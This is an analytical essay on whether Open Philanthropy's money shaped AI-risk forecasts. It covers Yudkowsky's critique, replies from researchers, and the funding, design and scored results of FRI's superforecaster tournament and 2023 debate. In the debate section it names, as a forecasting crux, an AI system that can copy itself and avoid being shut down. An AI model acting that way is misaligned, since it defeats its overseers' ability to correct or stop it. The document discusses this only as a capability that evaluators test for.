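
Yudkowsky said in advance that to change his mind, someone would have to show that, before ChatGPT, people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk had directed substantial funding, or that the funder had put its reputation behind their views. Dissent in internal discussions would not count, nor would a public statement that AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared such statements to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing, as others run for the lifeboats, that the ship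 has a 10% chance of sinking within the week. This sounds like a warning but makes people less likely to leave.

He calls the staff "very earnest people" and does not accuse them of lying. He says they failed to see how hard it is to form beliefs about AI that funders and friends have not influenced. In later replies on the Effective Altruism Forum, he guessed that they had settled on opinions that balanced the disapproval they would get from different people they cared about. He therefore counts only opinions from before ChatGPT made it respectable to expect powerful AI soon.

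A funder like this would be biased toward respectability. It would probably be more worried than most academics and much less worried than Yudkowsky, so Sacks could see the same 5% estimate as alarmist and Yudkowsky could see it as complacent. Critics who say the money favoured alarm and those who say it favoured reassurance therefore disagree partly about the money's effect and partly about what an unbiased researcher would have concluded.

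### Why low results could be evidence of bias

The usual defence of Open Philanthropy compares a funder biased toward alarm with a neutral one. Yudkowsky's argument adds a third possibility, a funder biased toward reassurance, which changes the result of the same arithmetic. The chances in the table below are again invented, and each possibility starts with a probability of one in three.

| The funder's bias | Chance of a low result | Probability after one low result | Probability after one alarming result |
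|---|---|---|---|
| Toward alarm | 30% | 17% | 56% |
| None | 60% | 34% | 32% |
| Toward reassurance | 85% | 49% | 12% |

A low result is still strong evidence against a bias toward alarm. But nearly all the probability removed from that hypothesis shifts to a bias toward reassurance, and the probability that the funder is neutral rises only from 33% to 34%. So the low results cannot show that the funder is unbiased if a bias toward reassurance was a serious possibility beforehand. Someone who initially thought a bias toward reassurance very unlikely would still think so afterwards. How seriously to take that possibility depends on other evidence about what the funder believed, how it spent its money and how its grantees behaved.

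### What the funder believed

Yudkowsky is mostly right about timelines. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed on LessWrong that a median of about 30 years and a risk of about 10% were fair summaries of Open Philanthropy's views around 2020. Shah did his doctorate at a Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy funded. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying on the other forum, thought Yudkowsky had overstated the difference but was right about its direction.

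The best evidence comes from Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI work from 2016 to 2022. In his reply, he quoted his 2021 forecast, which gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He now puts it above 50% by about 2031. He accepted that people might reasonably call his old timelines bad, but added that very few people at the time had made comparably specific forecasts that now look better.

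The documents give Yudkowsky less support on risk. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover "under 10% or over 90%". Readers first dated the statement to December, which would have been too late to count, but then found the August original. Karnofsky said in the thread that the range described his view for most of the period in question. That claim rests on his recollection, but the 2022 statement is on record and is incompatible with the opinion that Yudkowsky thought was dominant. Yudkowsky replied that it was still unhelpful to say on a sinking ship, and that "takeover" might include good outcomes. Another commenter thought Karnofsky had clearly meant something catastrophic.

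Others remembered Open Philanthropy's staff as worried about AI. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the grantee Redwood Research, recalled on LessWrong that most people working on the funder's AI risk grants had higher estimates of the risk than Carlsmith, whose paper Shlegeris had thought silly. Muehlhauser says he has held a high-risk view of superintelligence since 2010. William MacAskill had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report. These accounts agree, but all three men were close to the funder and gave them after short timelines had become respectable.

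Yudkowsky had also blamed effective altruists in Oxford. In 2017 Toby Ord asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw curves showing how likely they thought human-level AI was by each date, without seeing one another's answers. The eight medians he reported were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of the list is 2034, only 17 years after the exercise. This is good evidence against the claim about Oxford, but it does not show how Open Philanthropy spent its money.

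One recollection gives Yudkowsky some support. A LessWrong commenter described a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy. They feared that others would decide AI was important to get involved in without also hearing that it was dangerous. If the story is accurate, these two were more worried in private than Open Philanthropy's publications suggested, though their reasons for secrecy had little to do with respectability. The commenter named nobody, so outsiders can't check the account.

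A cynic might also suspect Open Philanthropy of holding back Tom Davidson's staff report, which pointed to shorter timelines than Cotra's, until such forecasts became fashionable. The report came out two months after ChatGPT. Someone who did much of the engineering for it recalled on LessWrong that the basic model existed by December 2021, and that Davidson then spent a year adding features, collecting comments and testing the results. Shah doubted that a slow, image-conscious organisation could have noticed the change in mood, reversed its policy and prepared a polished report within two months. A hasty reversal is therefore unlikely, but the engineer also said the report was essentially finished well before ChatGPT, so a cynic could still ask why it was not published sooner.

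All these replies concern what people believed, and Yudkowsky also assumes that the calmer beliefs were wrong. The commenter titotal objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that nobody can yet call them bad, because neither human-level AI nor ruin has arrived. On LessWrong, another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030. By the commenter's reckoning, his implied forecast will beat Cotra's if AI capable of killing everyone and running the economy alone arrives before 2037, and lose if it arrives later. Yudkowsky answered that he had told Cotra nobody knew the date, and had called her timelines too long only because people pressed him to say in which direction she was wrong.

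### How the beliefs affected the money

A funder can expect AI to take 30 years and still spend most of its money on the chance that it arrives in ten. Shlegeris said that Open Philanthropy did roughly this, because many of its staff thought they could do more good in cases where AI came soon and was hard to control. He believed that most AI safety funding went to scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky's two figures.

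For example, suppose a funder gives powerful AI a 20% chance of arriving within 15 years and an 80% chance of arriving later. Suppose also that a grant made today is ten times as likely to matter if AI comes early, because if it comes late, other people will have decades to do the same work. The early case gets a weight of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the late case gets 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The early case therefore accounts for 2/2.8, or about 71%, of the grant's expected good, even though the funder thinks it unlikely.

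Shlegeris could support the part about timelines with a 2016 document in which Karnofsky wrote that his belief in a more than 10% chance of powerful AI within 20 years was "important to my stance" on AI risk, and that without it the cause would have had a lower priority. This is stronger evidence than the passing concessions Yudkowsky had dismissed in advance, because Karnofsky was explaining why he planned to spend money. Shlegeris admitted that he had offered no comparable evidence about estimates of risk. He also did not go through the grants, so his claim about where most of the money went rests on his general impression.

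Yudkowsky replied that a funder who says AI is probably distant and survivable, but pays for some papers just in case, will get papers that do more harm than good. Shlegeris then asked, reasonably, whether the evidence he had given was relevant at all. Yudkowsky had asked whether people acting on shorter timelines and higher risks had ever directed the money. When Shlegeris gave him some evidence that they had, Yudkowsky raised a different objection, which may be correct, about the quality of the work it bought.

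Karnofsky defended his decisions separately from his predictions. He compared himself to a trader who needs to know whether to buy a share and how to limit the risk, but not the probability of every possible price. He said that between 2016 and 2022 he spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He also thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse, because many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy. He was defending his own record and relying on memory for how he spent his time. Still, his general point is sound, and it weakens any argument that goes directly from the funder's median forecast to its grants.

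There is better evidence that the funder cared about appearances. According to a LessWrong commenter, Open Philanthropy wrote in its published explanation of a grant to MIRI that the possible range was $500,000 to $1.5 million, and that it chose the bottom of the range because of the signal the grant would send. The commenter had also heard a rumour that academics had dismissed MIRI's people as cranks and that Open Philanthropy worried about being associated with them. If so, the most alarmed group in the field received up to $1 million less because Open Philanthropy was concerned about its own reputation. But the academics may have disliked MIRI's research more than its estimate of the risk, and a funder can avoid an unpopular institute without wanting anyone to report low estimates.

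### Whether grantees copied the funder

Like the critics who see a bias toward alarm, Yudkowsky blames both selection and researchers' guesses about what the funder wants, but he does not say how much each contributed. Nobody in the discussion named a researcher who changed an estimate after receiving a grant.

The most specific evidence against this view is a story Shah tells from his time at the Berkeley centre. He asked someone from Open Philanthropy what they believed about some question, and they declined to answer because they did not want grantees to adjust their beliefs to match the funder's. Shah found this frustrating and argued that he and his colleagues were too opinionated to adopt anyone's views without question. One conversation, recalled years later, can't show that Open Philanthropy had a policy. The story is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's memory of staff telling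 him which views would govern his funding, though the two men may have spoken to different people.

Even a strict rule of silence would have had a limited effect, because Open Philanthropy published long reports by its staff. A grantee who could not get an answer in conversation could look up Cotra's median or Carlsmith's 5%. Shah accepted that some communities deferred a great deal to the funder's views, but attributed this to its reputation for good thinking more than to its money. He said many LessWrong readers deferred to Yudkowsky in the same way. Cotton-Barratt agreed that it was confusing for such reports to come from a big funder, but thought it mattered much more that someone set out the reasoning in public.

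Shah was optimistic before either of the reports Yudkowsky complains about came out, so he did not get his optimism from them. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he gave a very rough guess of a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe of this kind, even without further work by people concerned about the long-term future. He gave that figure before taking other researchers' opinions into account. But he might have shared the funder's outlook from the start, as would be expected if the funder selected researchers who already agreed with it.

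Publishing the reasoning also made it easier to disagree, because critics could see exactly which assumptions they would have to change. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for short timelines, recalled on LessWrong putting his own assumptions into Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030, some 20 years earlier than hers. Yudkowsky took this as proof that people start with an intuition and then pick inputs to match. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, but agreed that people often fit models to what they already think. A model that can produce both answers leaves plenty of room for unconscious bias.

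### The forecasters

Yudkowsky was also suspicious of hired forecasters. He said a funder could hire superforecasters and get back an absurdly low probability of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A commenter on LessWrong assumed he meant the XPT, and pointed out that its report gave a higher figure than he had quoted. The XPT is also a poor example of bought reassurance because other donors funded it.

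A commenter earlier in the same thread raised a bigger difficulty, that the superforecasters were much more sceptical about AI progress than Open Philanthropy was. Cotra's 2020 report predicted that a developer would spend $1 billion on training a single AI system in 2025. Two years later, the superforecasters put the largest such cost at $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Forecasters who wanted to please Open Philanthropy, or whom it had chosen because they agreed with it, should have given figures closer to its own. The commenter thought a simpler explanation was that most of the world, including superforecasters, had badly underestimated AI.

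Yudkowsky answered that a funder may want to be contradicted, but only in comfortable ways. He illustrated this with a joke that the safest way to criticise a dictator is to complain that the country needs two of him. He argued that Open Philanthropy could show it was open-minded by paying people to tell it that AI was further off and less dangerous than it thought, but would have lost respect by taking his side. He cited the 2023 essay contest, where judges who wanted their views challenged gave the prizes to sceptics.

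The idea is not absurd, since institutions often do prefer critics who don't embarrass them. But the commenter replied that one could just as easily argue that a dysfunctional funder would want forecasters more extreme than itself, so that its own views looked moderate. If forecasters who agree with the funder are copying it, calmer ones are supplying welcome dissent, and more alarmed ones are making it look reasonable, then no forecast could count against the theory. Yudkowsky did commit himself to one direction, calmer dissent, which is better than allowing all three. But he offered no evidence that anyone had conveyed this preference to the forecasters.

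He also conceded that he should update somewhat toward the possibility that superforecasters were even worse at AI than Open Philanthropy and had delivered "an honest terrible report". Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist who had advised the funder, added that he had commissioned forecasts of AI progress that also turned out far too low. Another commenter had searched the funder's grants and concluded that it probably had not paid for those forecasts. Steinhardt corrected him or her, saying that Open Philanthropy had paid, apparently by giving the money directly to Hypermind, the forecasting company.

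That correction slightly supports Yudkowsky's theory, since the funder did pay for the low forecasts. But as a check, Steinhardt had also consulted some very good forecasters who specialised in AI, and progress surprised them too. He recalled that nearly everyone had underestimated how fast AI would improve on MATH, a set of competition problems, and that the better forecasters adjusted quickly after the first surprise. Forecasters trying to reassure a funder would have had less reason to correct themselves so soon.

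## The superforecasters' tournament: who paid and what it found

The best-known low estimate in the dispute comes from the XPT, the forecasting tournament that FRI ran in 2022. Its superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Open Philanthropy supported the team before and after the tournament, but other donors appear, from the available records, to have paid for the event itself. People assume otherwise when they cite the XPT as a sceptical study that Open Philanthropy funded or as reassurance that it bought.

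### Who paid for it

FRI published its report on the tournament in July 2023. In it, FRI thanks the Musk Foundation, Elon Musk's charity, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to projects meant to protect humanity's long-term future. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues list the amounts in *July 2021*, the fund's account of its grants that month. The economist Ezra Karger, the psychologist Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock had asked for $572,000. The fund paid $200,000, and another donor, whom the fund did not name, covered the remaining $372,000. The Musk Foundation is the obvious candidate, given FRI's acknowledgement, but that is an inference.

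The dates make it unlikely that Open Philanthropy paid for the tournament indirectly, through the Long-Term Future Fund. In spring 2021 the fund was seeking money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its *May 2021* (2021) mentions an application for $1–1.5 million, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, later gave the fund $675,000 through that channel. The fund gives 2 October 2021 as the payout date for the round that included the tournament, but it received $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy only at the end of that year, according to *Long-Term Future Fund*, a later account of its grants by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues.

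Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* lists a larger sum, $7,783,000, awarded in February 2022 as two grants to the Long-Term Future Fund and a sister fund. This sum probably includes the year-end money, so adding the two would count it twice. Subtracting $2,583,000 from it leaves exactly $5.2 million, which suggests that the year-end money was one of the two grants, recorded under a different date.

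Money is interchangeable, and the fund was already applying to large donors in the second half of 2021, so it may have spent more freely because it expected those applications to succeed. But even if the whole $200,000 is attributed to Open Philanthropy, its share of the planned budget is only 35%.

The two organisations were more closely connected through their staff. Asya Bergal, who wrote up the tournament grant, chaired the Long-Term Future Fund as a volunteer while working for Open Philanthropy. Bergal's supervisor there also sat on the board of the charity that housed the fund. Bergal wrote that the opinions in the write-up were personal, and that a grant from the fund was no indication of an applicant's chances with Open Philanthropy. By 2023 both organisations thought the overlap was too great and agreed that the fund's chair would step down. They hoped, among other things, that this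 would make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy.

An Open Philanthropy employee therefore helped decide to fund the tournament, although the money came from another organisation. Bergal's stated reason was that the tournament could produce estimates that outsiders would find more credible than Toby Ord's in *The Precipice*, which Bergal guessed were the best available. That reason does not favour high or low estimates.

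Open Philanthropy also funded Tetlock's team directly. Its *University of Pennsylvania — Forecasting Tournament Planning* records a $275,000 award in October 2021 for a detailed plan for "a possible large-scale forecasting tournament" on distant and hard-to-define events. That sounds very much like the XPT, which opened eight months later. But Schukraft, announcing Open Philanthropy's prize for the tournament report, wrote that the organization had provided no funding "specifically for the XPT".

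Both statements can be true. Tetlock's team had a complete design by the time the Long-Term Future Fund assessed its proposal, so it did not need the planning grant to come up with the tournament. But the design changed before June 2022, and the grant may have paid for some of the work on those changes, as well as for plans for something bigger. The case for calling the XPT "funded by Open Philanthropy" depends heavily on the planning grant, so anyone who counts that grant as funding for the XPT should say so.

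Tetlock also had a long history with the funder. Open Philanthropy had already recommended $500,000 for his forecasting research and $1,550,000 for a project on collaborative reasoning. *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting* dates the smaller grant to March 2016. Including the planning money, his projects had been awarded about $2.3 million before the tournament began, roughly four times the tournament's planned budget. If researchers shade their findings to please a funder, Tetlock's team had a reason to do so regardless of who paid for this study.

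### What Open Philanthropy paid for afterwards

Open Philanthropy recommended a $6,305,675 grant to FRI in December 2022, less than two months after forecasting closed. Good Ventures says the grant was for research on forecasting techniques and a new forecasting platform, with the aim of improving public policy and reducing existential risk. The grant was about 11 times the tournament's planned budget. It came too late to influence the forecasts, but FRI still had to write the report.

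FRI therefore published the 0.38% figure when it already depended financially on a funder that took AI risk much more seriously. It reported both groups' numbers and treated the disagreement as a puzzle, though it could have emphasized the experts' higher figures and treated the superforecasters as badly informed. This is some evidence against the idea that financial dependence makes grantees hide reassuring findings. The evidence would be stronger if the tournament had produced only low numbers, because a report with both high and low estimates gives a worried funder something to agree with.

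Some of the confusion about who funded the tournament probably comes from the $75,000 prize that Open Philanthropy later gave FRI for the report. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists the prize under the title "Forecasting Research Institute — Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament", which makes it look like a grant to run the tournament.

Open Philanthropy also lists $60,000 for an analysis of accuracy in large forecasting competitions. The largest award, for general support in 2025, came a year and a half after the report. Open Philanthropy says it partly funds research into the methodological problems of forecasting existential risk. Together with the grant for the debate on AI risk, these awards to FRI total about $16.7 million. FRI clearly did not lose the funder's support by publishing a low estimate of AI risk, though the awards supported a whole programme of forecasting research.

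### How the tournament worked

According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, FRI's summary of the results, the tournament ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (Some of FRI's posts swap the last two numbers.) The questions covered AI, biological threats, climate change and nuclear war, and ranged from events due within three years to the state of the world in 2100.

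Participants went through four stages. They first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and could revise their answers. In the third stage, the organisers put superforecasters and experts in teams together. In the fourth, each team read another team's forecasts and arguments, and its members could revise their answers a last time. This order let FRI see what each group thought before it met the other, and whether meeting the other group changed its views.

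Questions that would resolve within a few years could be scored in the usual way, with what statisticians call a proper scoring rule. One such rule, the Brier score, penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes an event is 20% likely, and says so, has an expected penalty of

0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.16.

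If the same person says 50%, the expected penalty rises to 0.25. Any answer other than 20% has an expected penalty above 0.16, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe.

Forecasts about 2100 can't be rewarded this way, because forecasters won't wait that long for a prize and couldn't collect one after human extinction. The organisers turned to reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other good forecasters will say. In the plan that Bergal summarised, the organisers would divide the superforecasters into two groups and reward each person for being close to the other group's median. If the groups can't coordinate, the easiest way to match each other should be to look for the right answer.

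Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had tested reciprocal scoring by randomly assigning some forecasters to it and others to an ordinary proper scoring rule, on questions whose answers could later be checked. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group that expected neither kind of scoring. In a further study, the researchers asked highly accurate forecasters to predict one another's estimates of the effects of government policy, another subject where the answers could not be checked.

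That is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but much weaker evidence that it gives the right answer about AI in 2100. If all the good forecasters share a blind spot, each will be rewarded for correctly predicting the others' mistake. The method can also discourage dissent. A superforecaster who privately thinks the risk is 5%, but expects the other group's median to be 0.5%, would earn more under the original plan by answering 0.5%. In the tournament, FRI asked people for their own beliefs separately from their predictions about others, which reduces this pressure but also means that their beliefs about 2100 were not directly rewarded for accuracy.

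The organisers also rewarded persuasion. They originally planned to have each mixed team write the best case it could for the superforecasters' median, and to pay the team more the further that case moved the other team's experts toward it. Moving a superforecaster toward the experts would have earned nothing. Under that rule, critics could reasonably have said that the tournament was designed to spread the views of the superforecasters, who turned out to be less worried than the experts. In the final version, participants had an incentive to persuade one another in both directions, with arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

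### What the forecasters concluded

By the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave it 3%, about eight times as much. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 1% and 6%.

The superforecasters' figure of 0.38% is low compared with the experts' but not with their own estimates for other dangers. They thought AI about ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100, and nuclear weapons about ten times as likely as natural causes. Anyone who quotes the 0.38% to show that AI deserves little attention should include these comparisons.

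The superforecasters' ranking was different for catastrophes, which the tournament defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. They put the chance of one by 2100 at 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI. They apparently thought that a nuclear war could easily kill hundreds of millions of people but would almost certainly leave survivors, while an AI disaster was less likely but harder to survive. By their figures, about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction (0.38 / 2.13), though this is only a rough guide because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.

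The superforecasters gave even lower odds for the near future. They put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, and the chance of it causing extinction by then at 0.0001%, or one in a million. These forecasts are extremely confident, and no forecaster has a long enough record to show whether the events they call one-in-a-million happen that often.

The superforecasters were optimistic partly because they expected powerful AI to be far off. When FRI asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070, their estimate of extinction risk by 2100 more than quadrupled. The 0.38% figure therefore doesn't directly apply for someone who now expects AGI within a few years, since it covers many scenarios in which AGI comes late or never. Even the higher estimate was well below the experts' 3%, which was not conditional on AGI arriving by 2070, so the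 two groups disagreed about how dangerous AGI would be as well as when it would come.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the version published in the International Journal of Forecasting, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments. The two sides disagreed most about long-run threats from AI. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when they have little fear that events will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

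That explanation could apply to either group. A superforecaster who has done well by assuming that dramatic changes rarely happen may also keep assuming this when it no longer works. The superforecasters' general record cannot settle the matter either, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no consistent link in the tournament between accuracy on short-run questions and any particular view of long-run risk.

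The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* in July 2024 in its stream for applied research. The work itself appeared as a journal article in 2025. Reviewers can check whether FRI chose its participants sensibly and analysed their answers correctly, but they are in no better position than anyone else to check a probability for 2100.

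### Whether the participants were typical

The experts in the tournament may not represent experts in general, which is the strongest reason to doubt the comparison between the two groups. FRI found that 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' 3% estimate may therefore partly reflect the opinions of a movement that has long worried about AI and whose members know one another and read the same arguments. A panel with more AI researchers who had never attended a meetup might have given a lower figure.

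This overlap is unsurprising given how participants were recruited. Tetlock's team invited people to apply through the Effective Altruism Forum in spring 2022. Bergal also thought that the organisers knew much more about forecasting than about existential risk, so she asked Max Daniel, who ran another effective altruist fund, to check in with them regularly and introduce them to people in the field. This was sensible because the organisers needed specialists, but it meant that they looked for experts partly through the social network whose AI views critics most distrust.

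But meetup attendance is a crude measure, because someone who went once counts the same as someone who organises the meetings. The direction of cause is also unclear, because a person who studies AI and becomes alarmed has a good reason to seek out others who feel the same. The best check would be to compare experts who had attended with equally knowledgeable experts who had not. If their estimates were similar, the movement's influence would be a poor explanation for the gap between experts and superforecasters.

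Participants' ties to effective altruism are more useful for assessing the argument about funder bias than the headline numbers are. The superforecasters had far fewer of these ties than the experts and gave much lower estimates of AI risk. This could be because the community around Open Philanthropy selects for worry about AI, or because people who study AI closely tend to become worried. The tournament could not separate the two explanations.

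The experts also dropped out at a much higher rate (51%) than the superforecasters (19%). Those rates would have reduced the original 80 experts to about 39 and the 89 superforecasters to about 72. Superforecasters would then have outnumbered experts by nearly two to one in the later stages, when the groups were supposed to learn from each other. The experts were also divided among several subjects, so some teams may have had nobody left who could make the case for AI risk well.

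It is hard to say which way the dropouts moved the experts' median. The final figure is too low if the most alarmed experts left because they thought their time was better spent on the problem, and too high if the sceptical ones left because the subject bored them. The losses also make the lack of persuasion less surprising. Continued disagreement after a debate is some evidence of how strong the arguments are, but much weaker evidence if half of one group has dropped out.

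Some of those who stayed later complained that discussion in their teams was thin and questioned how well qualified their teammates were. One who finished wrote that the tournament had felt like a drag at points, but that they carried on because they had promised to, believed in forecasting, and wanted the prize money. FRI counted millions of words exchanged over the four months. Both accounts may be right, since the words were spread over many teams and questions, and a few enthusiasts can write a great deal. The complaints come from people who chose to post them, so they are evidence that some teams worked badly, but not of how many did.

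FRI's surveys of the public raise a more basic doubt about all such small numbers. Respondents gave far lower probabilities of extinction when FRI asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, than when it asked for percentages. The likely reason is that people who think an event very improbable often write 1% or 2% when asked for a percentage, because these are the smallest whole numbers available. When asked for odds, they can just as easily write "one in a million", which is a probability 10,000 times lower than 1%.

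Superforecasters have much more practice with probabilities than the public and may be less easily swayed by the form of a question, but they have mostly practised on events whose chances lie between a few per cent and nearly 100%. A forecaster would need hundreds of resolved questions to check whether events given a 0.38% chance happen about once in 260 times. The two groups' AI estimates differ by a factor of eight, and some of that gap quite possibly comes from how people turn "very unlikely" into a number. The order of the estimates is probably more reliable than their exact size: the experts were more worried than the superforecasters, and the superforecasters thought AI was more likely to end humanity than any other danger they compared.

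## Whether the low forecasts survived debate and scoring

FRI has tested the superforecasters' low estimates twice since the XPT. In 2023 it paid sceptical participants to argue for eight weeks with people who thought AI might well destroy humanity, and the sceptics hardly changed their minds. In September 2025 it scored the tournament's short-run forecasts and found that the superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. The two results are compatible, because the debate was mainly about how dangerous AI would be, while the scored forecasts were about how fast it would improve.

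### The 2023 debate

Open Philanthropy paid for the debate, and its staff helped at several stages. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose 11 sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and had argued well for their forecasts. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the other side, FRI looked for 11 people likely to put the risk above 10%, starting with recommendations from Open Philanthropy's staff and then searching more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

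The sceptics prepared by reading a series of essays by Karnofsky and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Most of them also attended question sessions with experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The project was therefore a good test of whether the funder's arguments and money could make sceptical people more worried.

Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined such a catastrophe more narrowly than Carlsmith had, as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

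| | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Lowest and highest estimates at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Median hours worked | 80 | 31 |

Most of the small convergence came from the concerned side, and the debate caused little of it. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to governments and the public taking the risk more seriously, which was happening that spring after OpenAI released GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates for substantive reasons and four lowered them.

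The skeptics spent 80 hours on the case for AI risk, more than twice as long as their opponents, and by the end each side could list the other's main arguments fairly well. This makes it harder to attribute their low forecasts to a failure to engage with that case, as critics of the XPT had suspected of the superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that a deeper kind of understanding may exist, but they doubt that misunderstanding was the main cause of the disagreement.

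The two groups agreed that powerful AI would very likely arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

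The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, against 40% for the concerned group. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. Several sceptics said their own estimates were uncomfortably high, and one called a 1% risk "a high risk". Citing the 0.12% as evidence that these forecasters thought AI was safe would therefore be misleading.

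Much of the remaining disagreement was about starting assumptions. The sceptics thought many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned participants thought many things would have to go right for it to survive. Some invented numbers illustrate how these assumptions can lead to estimates close to those of the two groups. If extinction requires six independent steps, each with a one-in-three chance, the risk is (1/3)⁶, or 0.14%. If survival requires three independent safeguards to work, each with a 90% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics had left this argument about survival out of their list of the other side's best points. The sceptics may have understood each of the concerned group's claims without seeing how they fitted together.

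FRI also asked the participants to find cruxes, meaning events that would change their minds about the long-run risk if they happened by 2030. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said demonstrations of this kind would shift their views.

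The small expected change is partly a matter of arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of their possible future estimates:

P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe | event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe | no event)

If a sceptic's estimate is 0.1% and some event would raise it to 1%, the sceptic can't give that event more than a 10% chance, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Someone with a very low estimate must therefore expect it to stay low, however open-minded they are, though an unlikely event could still raise it a lot.

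Forum readers disagreed about what to conclude from the sceptics holding firm. One, who had been a forecaster in the XPT, argued that a complicated argument is probably weak if careful people remain unconvinced after many hours. Others replied that FRI had picked these people for their scepticism, so their reaction was a poor guide to how other forecasters would respond. They also pointed out that some of the concerned participants had equally good forecasting records.

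The sceptics started with low estimates but could still have raised them. They read Open Philanthropy's recommended material and earned an hourly wage from its grant, yet their median rose by only 0.02 percentage points. This is modest evidence against the idea that the funder's money easily makes people more alarmed. It is weaker evidence about grantees whose careers depend on the funder, because the sceptics' job lasted two months.

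### How the short-run forecasts did

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. Four were about how well AI would do on difficult tests. Three of these covered MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems met the organisers' standard for gold in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability that each group had given to what happened.

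| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every test. The superforecasters' median date for Olympiad gold was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI reached it in 2025. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, several systems had perfect scores at the July 2026 Olympiad.

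The four forecasting errors are better understood as one large mistake about the pace of AI than as four independent ones. The same improvements in language models raised all four scores, so anyone who underestimated those improvements was likely to be wrong four times. Multiplying the four probabilities together would therefore exaggerate the failure. It would put the chance of seeing all four results at about one in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' forecasts and about one in 500 based on the experts'.

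The forecasts of training costs suggest how the superforecasters made that mistake. In an analysis written with FRI, the researcher Rose Hadshar compared these forecasts with figures from Epoch AI. The superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, while the XPT experts' median forecast was $60 million, which was also Epoch's estimate for 2023. The superforecasters expected spending to grow by only 6–11% a year until 2050, while Epoch's range, based on past trends, was 34–91%. At Epoch's rates, $35 million in 2024 would grow to between about $200 million and $1.7 billion in 2030, but the superforecasters predicted $100 million.

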